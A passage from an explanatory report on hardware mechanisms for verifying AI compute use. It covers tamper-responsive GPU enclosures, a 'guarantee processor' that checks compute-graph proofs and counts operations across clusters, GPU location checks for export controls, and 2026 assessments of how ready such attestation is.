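of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all traffic to its memory would need about 11%.

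They favour replacing the network card because an outside company could make the new one without redesigning the accelerator. However, the card handles traffic between servers, not the data GPUs exchange over NVLink. It would also have to read the GPUs' memory, and a skilled attacker might falsify those readings. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks other companies' devices from reading that memory, so Nvidia might have to change the mode.

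The enclosure could have a fine conductive mesh in its walls and sensors that detect breaks in the mesh. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone disconnected the power. After detecting an intrusion, the enclosure would erase the keys. It could also destroy the accelerator by applying a surge of voltage, permanently altering thousands of tiny switches in the chip, or igniting a reactive material on the chip's surface. A simpler enclosure would only show inspectors that someone had opened it.

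Heat and repairs make either kind of enclosure difficult. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat out through the walls. One enclosure around a rack of 72 GPUs would be easier to build than 72 small ones. But if each GPU has the same 1% chance of failing in a year, there is a 52% chance that at least one in the rack will fail, and repairing it would mean opening the enclosure. Spare GPUs inside would reduce the need for this. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device.

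The rules must be updatable. The guarantee processor would install new rules only if at least *k* of *n* named parties, such as several governments, had signed them. To stop owners from ignoring updates, it would also require a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest acceptable version of the rules. If licences last three months, an owner can put off a new rule for that long. The signatories could abuse this power by imposing crippling rules. A basic set of permissions that nobody can revoke would protect owners, but if it had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

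### Where a proof checker would fit

The guarantee processor is the natural place for a certified checker. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which developers declare a job's *compute graph*, a list of all its calculations and data transfers, before the job starts. A developer could attach a proof that the graph obeys a rule, such as a limit of 10²⁶ operations. The guarantee processor would check the proof before letting the job begin.

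Petrie and Aarne note that Rice's theorem implies no method can decide every interesting question about how programs behave. A proof checker avoids this problem because the developer has to find the proof, and the checker rejects any job without one. Some jobs don't have a fixed graph, though. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, the data determine which parts run, so the proof would have to cover every possible route.

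The proof also says nothing about an accelerator that departs from the graph. The guarantee processor could repeat randomly chosen calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as fast as one of the 192 multiprocessors on a Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat about one calculation in 192. If the accelerator falsified *k* calculations and couldn't predict which ones would be repeated, the chance of catching it would be

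> 1 − (191/192)^*k*

That is 99.5% for 1,000 false calculations but only 5% for ten. The method would expose a completely different training run but could easily miss a small change.

A limit on total computation has to apply across the cluster. Adding up the totals that devices report would count some work twice. Suppose device A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every device whose work could have influenced its data. It sends these counts with its output, and the receiver keeps the higher count for each device. The counts for a million devices would take up about 30 megabytes.

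A developer could still disguise the result of an earlier run as new training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor examine outside data or that the hardware accept it only after a delay. With a three-month delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, reaching a total of 10²⁷ by restarting would take at least 30 months.

The inspectorate would need the guarantee processor to attest to the hashes of the checker, the rules and the code that compares the graph with the actual work. The evidence should also identify the accelerators in the enclosure, list the keys that can approve updates and show whether the enclosure is intact. Nvidia's report on the GPU would then be supporting evidence, and the inspectorate would depend on it much less.

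### Time and cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate the work for an outside group with $10 million to $100 million:

| Part | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows tampering | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Accurate compute graphs | About 24 |
| Automated rule checks | 14 or more |

The parts require at least 52 person-years of work in total, not counting the work of combining them. An April 2025 estimate was that deployment could take two to four years if the system was easy to add to existing hardware. If manufacturers had to build it into new accelerators, those were expected to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier development. These estimates don't include an enclosure that could stop a determined state.

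As a rough guide, they consider a cost increase of 1–2% tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it and 20% with high-level political support. The 10–13% that Asad and Grunseid measured for training is well above the 5% level, though a different design might reduce it.

### Checking where a chip is

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation does not show where a GPU is. Location matters for US export controls, which since October 2022 have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari observes that the controls depend on someone being able to detect chips diverted through other countries, but don't provide a way to do it.

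A timed reply, as in distance bounding, could show roughly where a chip is. If a server in Singapore receives a signed reply 4 milliseconds after sending a challenge, the signer is at most 600 km away. However, an owner who has extracted the key can leave a copy of it in Singapore and move the GPU anywhere. Ansari rates software for such checks as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. Petrie and colleagues would have an accelerator operate only if it could show that it was near an approved server.

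### How ready the hardware is

In April 2026, Ansari examined 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. Ansari rated attestation that builds on commercial products as near-term, but judged that attestation that could resist a state with physical access still needed research, as did flexHEG. One obstacle Ansari cited, the lack of support for several GPUs at once, is out of date because the B200 tests used eight, but the threat of physical attack remains.

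For treaties, Ansari would accept hardware that reveals tampering, because even a state could hardly dissect thousands of chips one by one. That is reasonable for attacks that require cutting into the chip, but less reassuring for the Intel and AMD processors that Nvidia's attestation depends on, where extracting a key can take 15 minutes per machine. A companion study of controls on running models, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), found 15 of 20 mechanisms with a commercial basis already in use, but none adequate when a state runs the model.

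The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view of current chips. It sets out what AI companies would need by 2028 or 2029 to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Accelerators would have to attest their firmware and authenticate one another without trusting the host. Blackwell falls short because it still relies on the main processor's TEE, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The standard is meant to protect a company from thieves and saboteurs rather than to check on the company itself.

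Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, states could get around both built-in chip features and attached monitoring devices. They recommend combining both with separate sensors, such as power meters, and with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The measures that rely on people could begin without new chips, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep it secret.
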